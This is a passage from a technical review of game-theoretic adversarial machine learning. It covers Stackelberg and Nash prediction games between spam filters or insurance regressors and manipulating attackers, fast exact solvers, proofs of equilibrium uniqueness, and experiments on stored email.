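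The method improved results somewhat in tests on 4,898 wines with quality ratings and 414 houses with sale prices. The simulated cheats altered a tenth of the test records and aimed two standard deviations above the true value. The error was lowest with δ = 0.95 and an attacker who controlled only one wine or two houses during training. When the attacker controlled many more records, the error rose to about the level of ordinary linear regression, so overestimating the attacker in that experiment removed the method's benefit but did little further damage. However, the cheats responded to an initial set of weights rather than to each model under test, so they were not followers in the Stackelberg sense.

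The paper also uses the simulated lies to find weak points. It suggests that chlorides are a vulnerable feature of the wine model because the attacker changed them very little. It seems at least as plausible that chlorides are not vulnerable. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the attacker changes the features with the largest weights most, so a small change means that the attacker had little to gain from changing that feature.

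### People who misjudge their chances

All these attackers calculate correctly, but *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they don't. Its setting is strategic classification, in which people alter their own features to get a favorable decision, such as a loan applicant who temporarily inflates a reported income. The model draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

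An applicant who changes x to ẋ at a cost c has a probability p of acceptance. The applicant also has a rough prior expectation r of being accepted, rounded to one of a few levels, and chooses ẋ to maximize

π(p)(1 − r)^α − κ π(1 − p) r^β − κλ c^β

The first term is the pleasure of acceptance, which is smaller for people who expected it. The second is the disappointment of rejection, and the third is the effort, scaled by λ. The factor κ makes losses count for more than gains. For example, an edit that brings a gain of 9 for an effort of 8 would normally be worth making, but with κ = 1.25 the effort counts as 10, so the applicant doesn't make it. The exponents α and β make each further unit of gain or loss count for less.

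The function π describes how people distort probabilities. With the paper's default setting, a 5% chance counts as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.

A classifier that expects rational applicants can go wrong in two ways. Suppose applicants with a score of 10 or more deserve a loan, and the bank raises the bar to 12 because it expects everyone to inflate their score by up to 2. If applicants don't inflate their scores, the bank rejects qualified people who score 11, which Lv and colleagues call over-defense. Under-defense occurs when applicants inflate their scores more than the bank expects. With a simple threshold, this does harm only when unqualified people pass whom the bank expected to stay below the bar.

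The experiments compared logistic regression trained against rational applicants with the same method trained against biased ones. These are the accuracies, in percent, for three of the six datasets:

| Data | Classifier expects | Rational applicants | Biased applicants | Mixed, 20% rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Rational | 78.5 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| Census income | Biased | 75.3 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
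| Credit card default | Rational | 76.1 | 69.5 | 72.1 |
| Credit card default | Biased | 77.0 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Spam | Rational | 83.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Spam | Biased | 82.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 |

Across all six datasets, classifiers that expected biased applicants gained 9 to 13 percentage points when the applicants were biased. When the applicants were rational, the effect ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 3. However, the simulated applicants had the same kinds of bias that the classifier assumed, with only slightly different parameters, so the large gains show the value of a nearly correct model of the attacker.

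Tests on data from real people are more informative. Lv and colleagues used records from earlier user studies in which people manipulated their features in a hiring task and a medical task. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 79.8% in the hiring task and from 71.9% to 78.3% in the medical task. The average distance between the predicted edits and people's actual edits fell by half in the hiring task and by about a third in the medical task.

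Fitting the method's parameters requires pairs of original and altered features, which spam filter providers usually lack. It is also unclear how well prospect theory describes professional spammers. A spammer who sends millions of messages and can count how many arrive has a much better chance of learning the true odds than someone who applies for one loan.

Lv and colleagues also bound the extra error caused by a wrong attacker model. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the distribution of altered data the learner expected is 0.05 from the distribution that arrives, the learner's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the best achievable. However, the proof compares classifiers on the same arriving data. In a Stackelberg game, a different classifier would have provoked different edits,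 so the bound does not cover the extra error from committing to the wrong classifier.

### More than one kind of attacker

A provider may also face several kinds of attacker. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows how likely each type of follower is but not which type it will meet. In the invented spam example, suppose that with probability q the senders act out of spite and flood the provider whatever it does, and that otherwise they want profit. The provider's average loss is then 2 + 6q with the link filter and 6 with the known-senders filter, whose loss is the same for both types of sender. The word filter is always worse than the link filter. If the provider must pick a single filter, the link filter is best when q is below two thirds.

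In this example, overestimating q does more harm than underestimating it. A provider who believes q is 0.8 when it is really 0.1 picks the known-senders filter and has a loss of 6 instead of 2.6. One who believes q is 0.1 when it is really 0.8 picks the link filter and has a loss of 6.8 instead of 6.

*A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) describes a two-level game that Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed in 2016. Its attacker types differ in how aggressively they change data and in whether they alter only malicious items or harmless ones too. At the lower level, the learner solves a separate Stackelberg game against each type, which produces one classifier per type. At the upper level, the learner solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game to determine how often to use each classifier, given the probability of each type. *Mixed Bayesian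 Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* later applied a nested game of this kind to deep networks that classify images.

Bayesian Stackelberg games are NP-hard to solve in general. The survey points to DOBSS, a solver from security research that turns the game into a linear program with some whole-number variables. The lower level helps by reducing the infinite range of possible classifiers to a short list.

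The survey also reports that overestimating attackers could reduce accuracy in the group's earlier work on support vector machines. One version of the learner, designed for attackers who move data anywhere within the valid range, lost accuracy when the real attacks were mild. Another, designed for attackers who stop before an attack loses its malicious value, did well overall however severe the attacks were, which fits the results of Benfield and colleagues with limited edits.

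The learner still needs the probabilities of the types. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues consider a leader who starts without them and plays many rounds against followers whose types come from the same unknown distribution. The leader tries to keep regret low, where regret is the total shortfall compared with the best strategy for the true probabilities. The leader must still know in advance which types exist and what each of them wants. A spam filter could learn this way how common spiteful senders are, but only if its designers had included them among the possible types.

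## Exact solutions when both sides use squared error

Brückner and Scheffer's solver can return a filter that is only locally best. But Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020) showed in *Optimal learning from verified training data* that the learner can compute the best commitment exactly when both sides use squared error loss.

Their learner predicts numbers instead of sorting messages. A health insurer, for example, predicts customers' medical costs from details such as age and smoking, and customers misreport these details to get a lower quote. Each training example consists of the original input x, the true value y and the prediction z that the attacker would like. The attacker chooses ẋ to minimize

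(wᵀẋ − z)² + γ‖ẋ − x‖²

where γ is the price of alterations. The learner wants the predictions on the altered data to be close to the truth, so it minimizes Σᵢ (wᵀẋᵢ − yᵢ)².

### How far a prediction moves

As in Theorem 1, the gradient is zero at the best reply:

(wᵀẋ − z)w + γ(ẋ − x) = 0

With the logistic loss, a solver has to work out numerically how far the input moves along w, but here the equation is linear. Taking the inner product with w and solving for the new prediction gives

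wᵀẋ = (γ wᵀx + ‖w‖² z) / (γ + ‖w‖²)

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction wᵀx and the target z. Suppose the insurer predicts costs in thousands of dollars with the weights (2, 1), and a customer's true details are (1, 1). The honest prediction is 3, the customer wants a prediction of 1, and γ = 5. Since ‖w‖² is also 5, the prediction is halfway between 3 and 1, at 2, and the customer reports (0.6, 0.8).

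If the insurer doubles the weights, the honest prediction is 6. The target now counts for 80% of the average, so the prediction after manipulation is 2 again. With weights ten times the original, the manipulated prediction is about 1.29. Unlike the attacker with the linear loss, the customer never pushes the prediction past the target, no matter how large the weights are.

Substituting the reply into the learner's cost leaves a problem in w alone:

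minimize over w:  Σᵢ [ (γ wᵀxᵢ + ‖w‖² zᵢ) / (γ + ‖w‖²) − yᵢ ]²

The attacker's optimization is gone, but the fraction makes the problem nonconvex.

### From thirty semidefinite programs to one

Bishop and colleagues find the lowest achievable error by repeated halving. Write α for ‖w‖²/γ. Multiplying out the fraction shows that the weights w achieve a total squared error below some number q exactly when

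Σᵢ [wᵀxᵢ + α zᵢ − (1 + α) yᵢ]² − q(1 + α)² < 0

The search starts with q between 0 and Σᵢ yᵢ², which is the error when all the weights are zero. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the lowest achievable error, and repeats. If Σᵢ yᵢ² is a million and the tolerance is 0.001, 31 halvings are enough.

Each test is also a nonconvex problem, because w and α must satisfy ‖w‖² = γα. The S-lemma, a theorem about quadratic functions, removes this difficulty when there is only one such equation. It implies that the left side above is nonnegative wherever the equation holds if and only if there is a number λ for which the left side plus λ(‖w‖²/γ − α) is nonnegative everywhere.

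A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix M of its coefficients is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Optimizing a linear function under such a condition is called semidefinite programming. These problems are convex, so standard solvers can find the global optimum, but slowly when the matrix is large.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* that the halving is unnecessary. Since q enters the matrix linearly, the solver can choose q and λ together and make q as large as the condition allows. This largest q is the lowest achievable error, because the condition holds exactly when no weights give an error below q. One semidefinite program replaces about 30 of nearly the same size.

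They then changed coordinates so that the matrix has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and in the last row and column. This splits the matrix condition into simple inequalities, which form a second-order cone program, a type of problem that solvers handle much faster. It follows from these inequalities that the lowest achievable error is

max over λ of  ¼ [ a − λ − Σⱼ bⱼ² / (eⱼ + λ/γ) ]

where a, bⱼ and eⱼ are numbers computed from the data and the denominators must not be negative. The search is now over a single number. The new coordinates have a price, though. They require an eigendecomposition of a matrix with a row and a column for every feature, and the time for this typically grows with the cube of the number of features.

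These are the running times in seconds on synthetic data, with the eigendecomposition included in the last column:

| Examples | Features | Halving | One semidefinite program | Cone program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 956 | 69 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 7,496 | 178 | 0.78 |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | not run | 8,769 | 13 |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than 20,000 times is for 2,000 features and excludes the time taken by the eigendecomposition. Including that time lowers the speed-up to about 9,700 times. The gains on real data were smaller. The cone program was about 1,000 times faster than halving when predicting the number of comments on 52,397 blog posts with 281 features, and about 40 times faster on 1,338 insurance records.

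### Least squares on a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, got rid of the eigendecomposition with a change of variables:

w̃ = 2√γ w / (γ + ‖w‖²)  and  α̃ = (‖w‖² − γ) / (‖w‖² + γ)

The new variables always lie on a sphere of radius 1, because

‖w̃‖² + α̃² = [4γ‖w‖² + (‖w‖² − γ)²] / (‖w‖² + γ)² = (‖w‖² + γ)² / (‖w‖² + γ)² = 1

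The target's share in the weighted average, ‖w‖²/(γ + ‖w‖²), equals (1 + α̃)/2, and the honest prediction's contribution is (√γ/2) w̃ᵀx. The prediction after the attacker's reply is therefore

(√γ/2) w̃ᵀx + ((1 + α̃)/2) z

This is linear in the new variables. The learner has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

The map is a version of stereographic projection, which cartographers use to draw a globe on a flat sheet. Zero weights map to the south pole, where α̃ = −1. Weights with ‖w‖² = γ map to the equator, where the prediction is halfway between the honest value and the target. Larger weights map to points closer to the north pole, where α̃ = 1. No finite weights map to the north pole itself, where the inverse formula, w = √γ w̃/(1 − α̃), would divide by zero.

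The north pole can nevertheless be the best point on the sphere. Suppose two customers both have the single feature x = 1, their true values are 1 and −1, and each wants the learner to predict their true value. With γ = 1, the total squared error is 2/(1 + w²). This error keeps falling as w grows in magnitude, so there is no best weight. The learner does best in the limit, where the customers fully determine their own predictions.

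Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the original problem has an optimal solution. They prove that the sphere then has an optimal point other than the north pole, which converts back into optimal weights. The assumption is mild because the north pole can be optimal only if, for every feature, the gap between y and z times that feature sums to zero over the examples. The 2021 paper argues that this has probability zero when the values and targets come from a reasonable distribution.

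A sphere is not a convex set, so a solver could still stop at a point that is only locally best. But there is a test for global optimality. Put w̃ and α̃ together in one vector r and write the squared error as rᵀHr + 2gᵀr plus a constant. A point r on the sphere is a global optimum exactly when some number λ satisfies

(H + λI) r = −g, with H + λI positive semidefinite

where I is the identity matrix. Researchers had already developed fast methods for a closely related problem, in which r may lie anywhere inside the sphere. The one that worked best here, a nested Lanczos method, starts from g and repeatedly multiplies by H. It then looks for the best point on the sphere among combinations of the resulting vectors, which is a much smaller problem. Multiplying by H requires only the nonzero entries of the data, so the method is particularly fast on sparse data.

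On extremely sparse synthetic data with 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and an average of three nonzero entries per example, the Lanczos method took 0.037 seconds. The cone program took 991 seconds, including 912 for the eigendecomposition, so the Lanczos method was more than 26,000 times faster. The speed-up was only about 60 times on dense data with 5,000 examples and 10,000 features, where the two methods took 1.6 and 95 seconds.

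The faster method was almost as accurate as the cone program. On four real datasets, their minimized errors differed by at most about 0.003%, and their errors on held-out data by at most about 0.05%.

### Whether the method recovers the true weights

Li and Liu (2024) conclude in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* that the weights computed by the sphere method converge to the true weights w₀ as the numbers of examples and features grow together, as long as there are fewer features than examples. They assume that attackers have altered the data in response to w₀, that each true value y is the resulting prediction plus random noise, and that the inputs and targets are independent draws from a normal distribution. In their simulations, with half as many features as examples, the error in the weights fell toward zero as the number of examples rose from 4,000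 to 16,000.

The theorem is hard to reconcile with known results on ordinary regression. When γ is very large, attackers alter no data and the game becomes ordinary least squares. At the noise level and ratio of features to examples that Li and Liu simulated, least squares leaves an error of about 0.1 in the weights, however large the numbers of features and examples become. One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It replaces products of the error and a random vector with their averages, as if the two were independent, but the optimization determines the error after the vector is drawn.

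The set-up is also unusual in that altering the data changes the true values. A customer who lies about smoking gets a different quote but has the same medical bills.

### A solver that splits the problem

The solver in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, from April 2026, uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It separates the least-squares problem from the sphere by keeping two versions of the solution. The first, r, makes the squared error small but may leave the sphere, while the second, s, always lies on it. A third vector, v, accumulates the disagreement between them. With a penalty η on this disagreement, each round consists of three updates:

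r ← (H + (η/2)I)⁻¹ (−g + (η/2)(s + v))

s ← (r − v) / ‖r − v‖

v ← v + s − r

The matrix in the first update never changes, so the solver factorizes it once and reuses the result in every round. The table compares running times in seconds from the 2022 and 2026 papers, both for 15,000 examples and 30,000 features with γ = 0.1:

| Nonzero entries | Cone program, 2022 | Lanczos, 2022 | Cone program, 2026 | Lanczos, 2026 | ADMM, 2026 |
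|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,539 | 2.4 | 516 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,082 | 0.24 | 467 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| 0.01% | 991 | 0.04 | 342 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

ADMM was faster than the Lanczos method only on the sparsest data, and even there it was slower with 90,000 examples. The comparison is also puzzling because, on the newer computer, the cone program ran two to three times faster than in 2022, but the Lanczos method ran up to 36 times slower. No ADMM time in the table is shorter than the corresponding Lanczos time from 2022.

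The paper's argument for global optimality also has a gap. It shows that the method converges to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions and treats every such point as a global optimum, but on a sphere the point with the largest error satisfies these conditions too. A point that satisfies them is a global optimum exactly when H + λI is positive semidefinite, which a user could check after the solver stops. In the tests on wine, insurance and building data, the solver's minimized error was always within 0.01% of the cone program's, so the gap seems to matter little in practice.

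### What the exact solution gains

Bishop and colleagues tested whether the better optimum leads to better predictions on the insurance records, where annual costs ranged from $1,000 to $63,000. Their simulated customers wanted a prediction either $100 or $300 below their true costs. The exact method had a lower mean squared error than Brückner and Scheffer's formulation and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) at every γ tested. At the higher values of γ, its predictions were at least $45 more accurate than ridge regression's when customers wanted a $100 reduction, and at least $120 more accurate when they wanted a $300 reduction.

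Brückner and Scheffer's formulation behaved erratically at high γ. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) called a baseline, apparently this one, "suspiciously bad", but later wrote that the author response had settled the concerns about the experiments.

A more serious problem is that the simulated customers know their own medical costs exactly. As the weights grow, every prediction approaches the customer's target, which for a modest customer is the true cost minus $100. An insurer with enormous weights would therefore be off by almost exactly $100 for every modest customer, whatever the features were. The insurer could reach errors of about $100 and $300 this way without learning anything from age or smoking, and the savings of $45 and $120 are improvements on those errors. Real customers have only a rough idea of next year's medical bills, so their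 targets would reveal much less.

The wine test has the same flaw. It uses 1,599 red wines with quality scores, and the modest producers want a score of at least 6. If a wine's true score is already 6 or more, the target equals that score, so its producer alters the data to correct the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the threshold in 2021, and the exact methods still had the lowest errors. But wines with true scores above the noisy threshold still had those scores as their targets.

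The faster solvers do not remove these limits, and they are hardly needed for the real datasets, since none has more than 281 features. The learner still needs training data with the original inputs, the true values and the attackers' targets. Bishop and colleagues concede that the targets may be impossible to know in advance, and suggest that a learner could instead update its beliefs about them over repeated rounds.

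The learner also has to know γ, which must be the same for every customer. If γ varied between customers, each prediction would be a different weighted average of the honest value and the target, and no single change of variables would put them all on one sphere.

NeurIPS's summary of the reviews called the setting "fairly narrow", and one reviewer doubted that the analysis would extend beyond linear regression. The derivation relies on linearity because a given edit to the input of a linear model changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the original input. In a neural network, the effect of an edit depends on the input, so the attacker's best reply generally has no closed form, and the attacker's optimization problem may have several local optima.

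## The same contest with simultaneous moves

In all the solvers so far, the attacker sees the filter before replying. In their 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues kept the two cost functions but had the learner choose w and the attacker choose the rewritten messages ẋ at the same time, so neither can react to the other. They call this model a Nash prediction game, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, written (w*, ẋ*).

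Brückner gives the example of a provider that filters outgoing mail. A sender who misjudges the filter is likely to lose the account, and if the provider lets spam out, other providers may block its server. Neither has much time to correct a mistake, so each has to predict the other's move.

### When an equilibrium is worth playing

The filter w* is the learner's best choice against ẋ*, but it may be a poor choice if the attacker does something else. Brückner and colleagues list four assumptions under which each player can reasonably expect the other to play the equilibrium:

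1. Both players move simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and all the available actions.
3. Both are rational, meaning that each minimizes its own cost.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The second assumption requires the attacker to know the learner's loss function, λ and training emails, since the learner's cost is a sum over those emails. An attacker who knows all this can compute w* without seeing the filter.

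The fourth assumption matters because the players cannot agree on which equilibrium to play. Suppose the training data consist of a single spam message that uses a certain word ten times, so x = 10. Both players use the logistic loss, with λ = 0.001 and ρ = 1. This game has three equilibria. In one, the filter gives the word a weight of 1.01 and the sender uses it 8.99 times (the model allows fractions). In another, the weight is 15.05 and the sender removes the word almost completely. The third lies in between. Each cell lists the learner's cost, followed by the attacker's:

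| | Sender uses the word 8.99 times | Sender uses the word 0.04 times |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1.01 | 0.0006, 9.6 | 0.67, 50.3 |
| Weight 15.05 | 0.11, 135.8 | 0.53, 50.6 |

Both players are better off in the first equilibrium, but neither gains by switching away from the second unilaterally. If the learner plays its strategy from the first and the sender plays its strategy from the second, the learner's cost is 0.67, which is higher than in either equilibrium. If the reverse happens, the sender's cost is 135.8, also higher than in either. Brückner and colleagues warn that such mismatches can lead to arbitrarily high costs for both players.

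Having several equilibria does not always hurt the defender. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies a game with finitely many actions in which both players have the same best responses as in a certain zero-sum game. Every equilibrium of this game gives the defender the same expected payoff, although the attacker's payoff can vary. The defender also loses nothing if the two players choose strategies from different equilibria, because in a zero-sum game any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

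### Existence

Brückner and colleagues prove that the game has at least one equilibrium under three conditions. Both loss functions must be convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score. The penalties on large weights and on edits must be strongly convex and twice continuously differentiable. The sets of allowed weights and allowed messages must be nonempty, convex and compact, meaning they are bounded and contain their boundaries.

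Under these conditions each player has exactly one best response to anything the other does, and it changes continuously with the other's choice. Brückner illustrates the rest of the argument with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. On a square with one player's choice on each axis, one player's best responses form a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and the other's form a curve from the bottom to the top. The curves must cross, and every crossing is an equilibrium. They can cross three times, as they do in Brückner's illustration and in the example above.

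The condition on the allowed messages fails if a word can only be present or absent, because a convex set that contains 0 and 1 also contains every value in between. Brückner and colleagues therefore let the attacker use fractional values here too. They expect this to make the filter somewhat too defensive, but less so than a worst-case filter. Requiring bounded values is hardly a restriction, because the learner can set the bounds arbitrarily large.

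### Uniqueness

To rule out a second equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues use a criterion that J. Ben Rosen published in 1965. Write a = (w, ẋ) for a pair of choices, and let g(a) be the vector that lists the gradient of the learner's cost with respect to w, followed by the gradient of the attacker's cost with respect to each message. At an equilibrium a, no player can lower its cost by moving toward another allowed pair b, so g(a)ᵀ(b − a) ≥ 0. If b is also an equilibrium, then g(b)ᵀ(a − b) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

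(g(a) − g(b))ᵀ(a − b) ≤ 0

A game in which the left side is positive for every two different pairs therefore has at most one equilibrium. This is the case if the matrix J of the derivatives of g is positive definite, meaning that vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. (The argument still works if each player's part of g is multiplied by a positive constant, and the proof uses cᵢ/dᵢ for message i.)

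The theorem of 2012 adds two main conditions to make J positive definite. The first is that both losses have the same curvature at every score and for both labels:

ℓ″(wᵀẋ, y) = ℓₐ″(wᵀẋ, y)

The curvature terms in vᵀJv then combine into a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction. It means that the two losses can differ only by a linear function of the score. The logistic loss passes the test. On legitimate mail the learner and the attacker have the same loss, and on spam the attacker's loss minus the learner's is

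log(1 + exp(wᵀẋ)) − log(1 + exp(−wᵀẋ)) = wᵀẋ

which is linear. But an attacker with a linear loss has no curvature at all, so the theorem does not cover that attacker against a learner with the logistic loss. It also excludes the attacker whose loss is the negative of the learner's, because the curvature then has the wrong sign.

The second condition sets a minimum for the product of the two regularization parameters. With the penalties used here, it is

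λρ > n τ² Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

where τ is the largest possible value of ½|ℓ′ + ℓₐ′|, half the absolute sum of the two losses' slopes. The penalties give each player's cost curvature in that player's own choice, and the slopes measure how strongly one player's choice shifts the other's gradient. The bound ensures that the first effect outweighs the second. If every email matters equally to both players, cᵢ = dᵢ = 1/n and the condition becomes λρ > τ². For the logistic loss τ is always below 1, so a product of at least 1 is enough. In the example with three equilibria, the product was 0.001. If the learner raises λ to 1, only one equilibrium is left, with a weight of about 0.34 and a sender who uses the word about 9.67 times.

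Legitimate mail makes the bound stricter. If all the training mail were spam, τ would be below ½ and a product of ¼ would be enough, because on spam the two slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel. On legitimate mail both players want a low score, so the slopes add up and the players can reinforce each other's choices. If the filter treats a word as a sign of honest mail, honest senders gain by using it, which makes the word a more reliable sign. The same could happen with a different word, and that would be another equilibrium.

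The bound also changes when some emails matter more than others. If there are 400 emails and both players care almost exclusively about the same 40, the product has to be about 10. If the players care about different emails, it can be close to zero.

The bound also implies that the easier it is to rewrite messages, the more the learner has to regularize. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, because a weakly regularized filter will do poorly anyway if future mail differs greatly from the training mail. This is a reason to choose a larger λ, but the λ that gives the best predictions could still be too small to satisfy the bound.

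The theorem's last, technical condition is that either both players agree on how important each email is, or the penalty for editing one email does not depend on the edits to others. The squared distance satisfies the second.

### The error in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer published a uniqueness theorem in 2009. Brückner and colleagues write that in 2010 Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in its proof. Kanzow then became a co-author of the revised version.

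The old proof split J into two matrices, showed that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that J was positive definite. This would be correct for symmetric matrices, but J is generally not symmetric. For example, both eigenvalues of the matrix A with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) are 1, but A is not positive definite, because vᵀAv = 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 for v = (1, −1). Adding two matrices with positive eigenvalues can also produce a negative one. The sum of A and its transpose has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2), and one of its eigenvalues is −2.

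The new proof splits J into three matrices and checks the sign of vᵀJv directly. The first matrix's contribution is nonnegative because of equal curvature, and the second's is nonnegative because of the bound on λρ. The third contains the remaining curvature of the penalties, which cannot be negative.

### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

Brückner and colleagues apply the theorem to two filters. Nash logistic regression uses the cost functions of the Stackelberg game with a logistic attacker, and the learner also uses the logistic loss. The slope of the logistic loss is never zero, so every rewritten training email contributes to the weights, however clearly the filter classifies it. An ordinary support vector machine avoids this because the hinge loss is flat for emails well on the correct side of the decision boundary. But the hinge loss has a kink, where its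 second derivative does not exist.

For the Nash support vector machine, they therefore designed a smooth replacement, the trigonometric loss. With m = y·wᵀẋ and a smoothing width ε, it is

- −m if m < −ε
- (ε − m)/2 − (ε/π) cos(πm/(2ε)) if −ε ≤ m ≤ ε
- 0 if m > ε

Its curvature is the same for m and −m, so the learner's and the attacker's losses have equal curvature here too. The requirement is the same as for logistic regression, except that with equal stakes λρ must be strictly greater than 1. The loss is flat beyond ε, so a sender whose message scores below −ε has no reason to edit it. This suits legitimate mail better than the logistic loss, which always leaves a small incentive to edit.

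*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) smooths the hinge loss in another way, by letting both players randomize. The learner draws the weights from a normal distribution, the attacker does the same for each message, and the players choose the means and standard deviations. Averaging the loss over these random draws removes its kink.

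Their uniqueness theorem requires that the smallest curvature of the learner's cost in the learner's own choice, multiplied by the same quantity for the attacker, exceed a measure of how strongly the players influence each other. It does not require equal curvature, but when curvature is unequal, this measure includes terms that grow with the weights and the features, so the regularization may have to be much stronger. Rota Bulò and colleagues gave up the guarantee of uniqueness by leaving their filter's separate threshold without a penalty, because they thought that forcing the equilibrium to be unique might give worse results.

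### Two ways to find the equilibrium

Searching for the equilibrium by having the players take turns responding to each other may never converge, as in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation of spammers and filters. Brückner and colleagues offer two solvers that converge to the equilibrium when the theorem's conditions hold.

The line-search solver adds up how much each player could reduce its loss by switching to a best response while the others stayed put. This total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the solver tries to reduce it. In each round, it computes every player's best response and moves all the players toward those responses. It first tries the full step, then a fifth of it, then a twenty-fifth, and so on until the total falls by enough. The solver usually needs only a few rounds, but it must solve several optimization problems in each one.

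The extragradient solver avoids these inner problems. It takes a trial step in which both players move to lower their own costs, and computes the gradients at the trial point. It then returns to the starting point and uses those gradients, which reflect the other player's likely move, to take the actual step. If a step leads outside the allowed sets, the solver moves to the nearest allowed point. Each round takes little computation, but the solver often needs several thousand rounds.

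To test what happens when the bound fails, Brückner and colleagues ran both solvers from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The solvers always found the same equilibrium, up to rounding error, when λρ was at least 1, and still did when it was too small by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge and others moved toward different equilibria. (The text gives these violations as factors of 8 and 16, but the graph's key gives 16 and 64.) The bound is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary on real email, which is unsurprising, since τ gets close to 1 only for legitimate messages with very high spam scores.

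Rota Bulò and colleagues adapted the extragradient solver to their randomized game. They state that it converges whenever the game meets their conditions for an equilibrium to exist, but this seems to be a mistake. Their argument works only if (g(a) − g(b))ᵀ(a − b) is never negative, which would make every point on the line between two equilibria an equilibrium too. The example with the repeated word meets the existence conditions, but its three equilibria are isolated points.

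### What each solution requires

The leader–follower solution is well defined under fewer conditions. Theorem 1 requires a smooth, convex loss for the attacker, but it does not restrict the curvature of the learner's loss or put a lower limit on λρ. Multiple equilibria in the simultaneous game also stop being a problem, because the attacker sees which filter the learner has chosen. In the example above, a learner who moves first can commit to a weight of 1.01, and the sender's best reply is then to use the word 8.99 times. The learner no longer risks ending up at the worse equilibrium, with a weight of 15.05.

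Simultaneous moves have an advantage when feature values are bounded, for example between 0 and 1. Brückner and Scheffer had to drop such bounds from the Stackelberg game to keep the attacker's best reply differentiable. In the Nash game, each player treats the other's choice as fixed, so nobody has to differentiate a best reply, and the bounds help guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

When its conditions hold, the Nash game is also easier to solve reliably, because both Nash solvers converge to the only equilibrium from any starting point, while the Stackelberg solver may stop at a filter that is only locally best. However, the Nash solvers have more to compute. With 400 training emails, each described by 400 numbers, they have to find 160,000 numbers for the rewritten messages as well as the 400 weights. The Stackelberg solver needs only one number per message.

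## Tests on years of real email

Between 2009 and 2012, Brückner and his co-authors tested both leader–follower and simultaneous-move filters on stored email. They trained each filter on some of the oldest messages in a collection and ran it on the later ones, some of which arrived years afterwards.

### A first test of the Nash filter

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer ran tests on 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private ones from 2000 to 2007. They drew 200 training messages at a time from the 6,000 oldest. The simulated sender could edit only spam. It could change a word's value by at most half, so it could not add new words.

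The tests used two kinds of sender, one who wanted spam delivered and one whose loss was the exact opposite of the learner's. Filters trained against either sender did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine or logistic regression. But giving the sender its own aims made little difference. The filter that assumed opposite losses did slightly better on the public mail, and the two filters did not differ significantly on the private mail.

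The distinction mattered only when the players' costs differed more. In a further test, the provider paid to store every message it did not delete, in proportion to its size, while all spam messages mattered equally to the sender. The Nash filter offered the best trade-off between storage and delivered legitimate mail at almost every threshold. It also beat ordinary filters that took the storage costs into account, so its advantage did not come only from using this information.

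### The 2011 comparison

For the Stackelberg filters, Brückner and Scheffer used four larger collections:

| Collection | Emails | Features | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

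TREC is a series of text-retrieval evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. The spam in the mailing-list collection comes from a spam trap, a set of addresses that exist only to attract spam. The collection's legitimate mail comes from a different source, so a filter may partly learn to tell the two sources apart.

Brückner and Scheffer drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest emails in each collection and trained every type of filter on them. They repeated this 20 times. They split the newer emails into 20 blocks in order of arrival. For each block they compared the filters' F-measures (F1 scores), which combine precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that is blocked). A statistically significant difference counted as a win for the better filter. There were four collections with 20 blocks each, so each pair of filters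 was compared 80 times.

These are the wins and losses of each filter in the left column:

| | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | SVM for invariances | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic attacker | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear attacker | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
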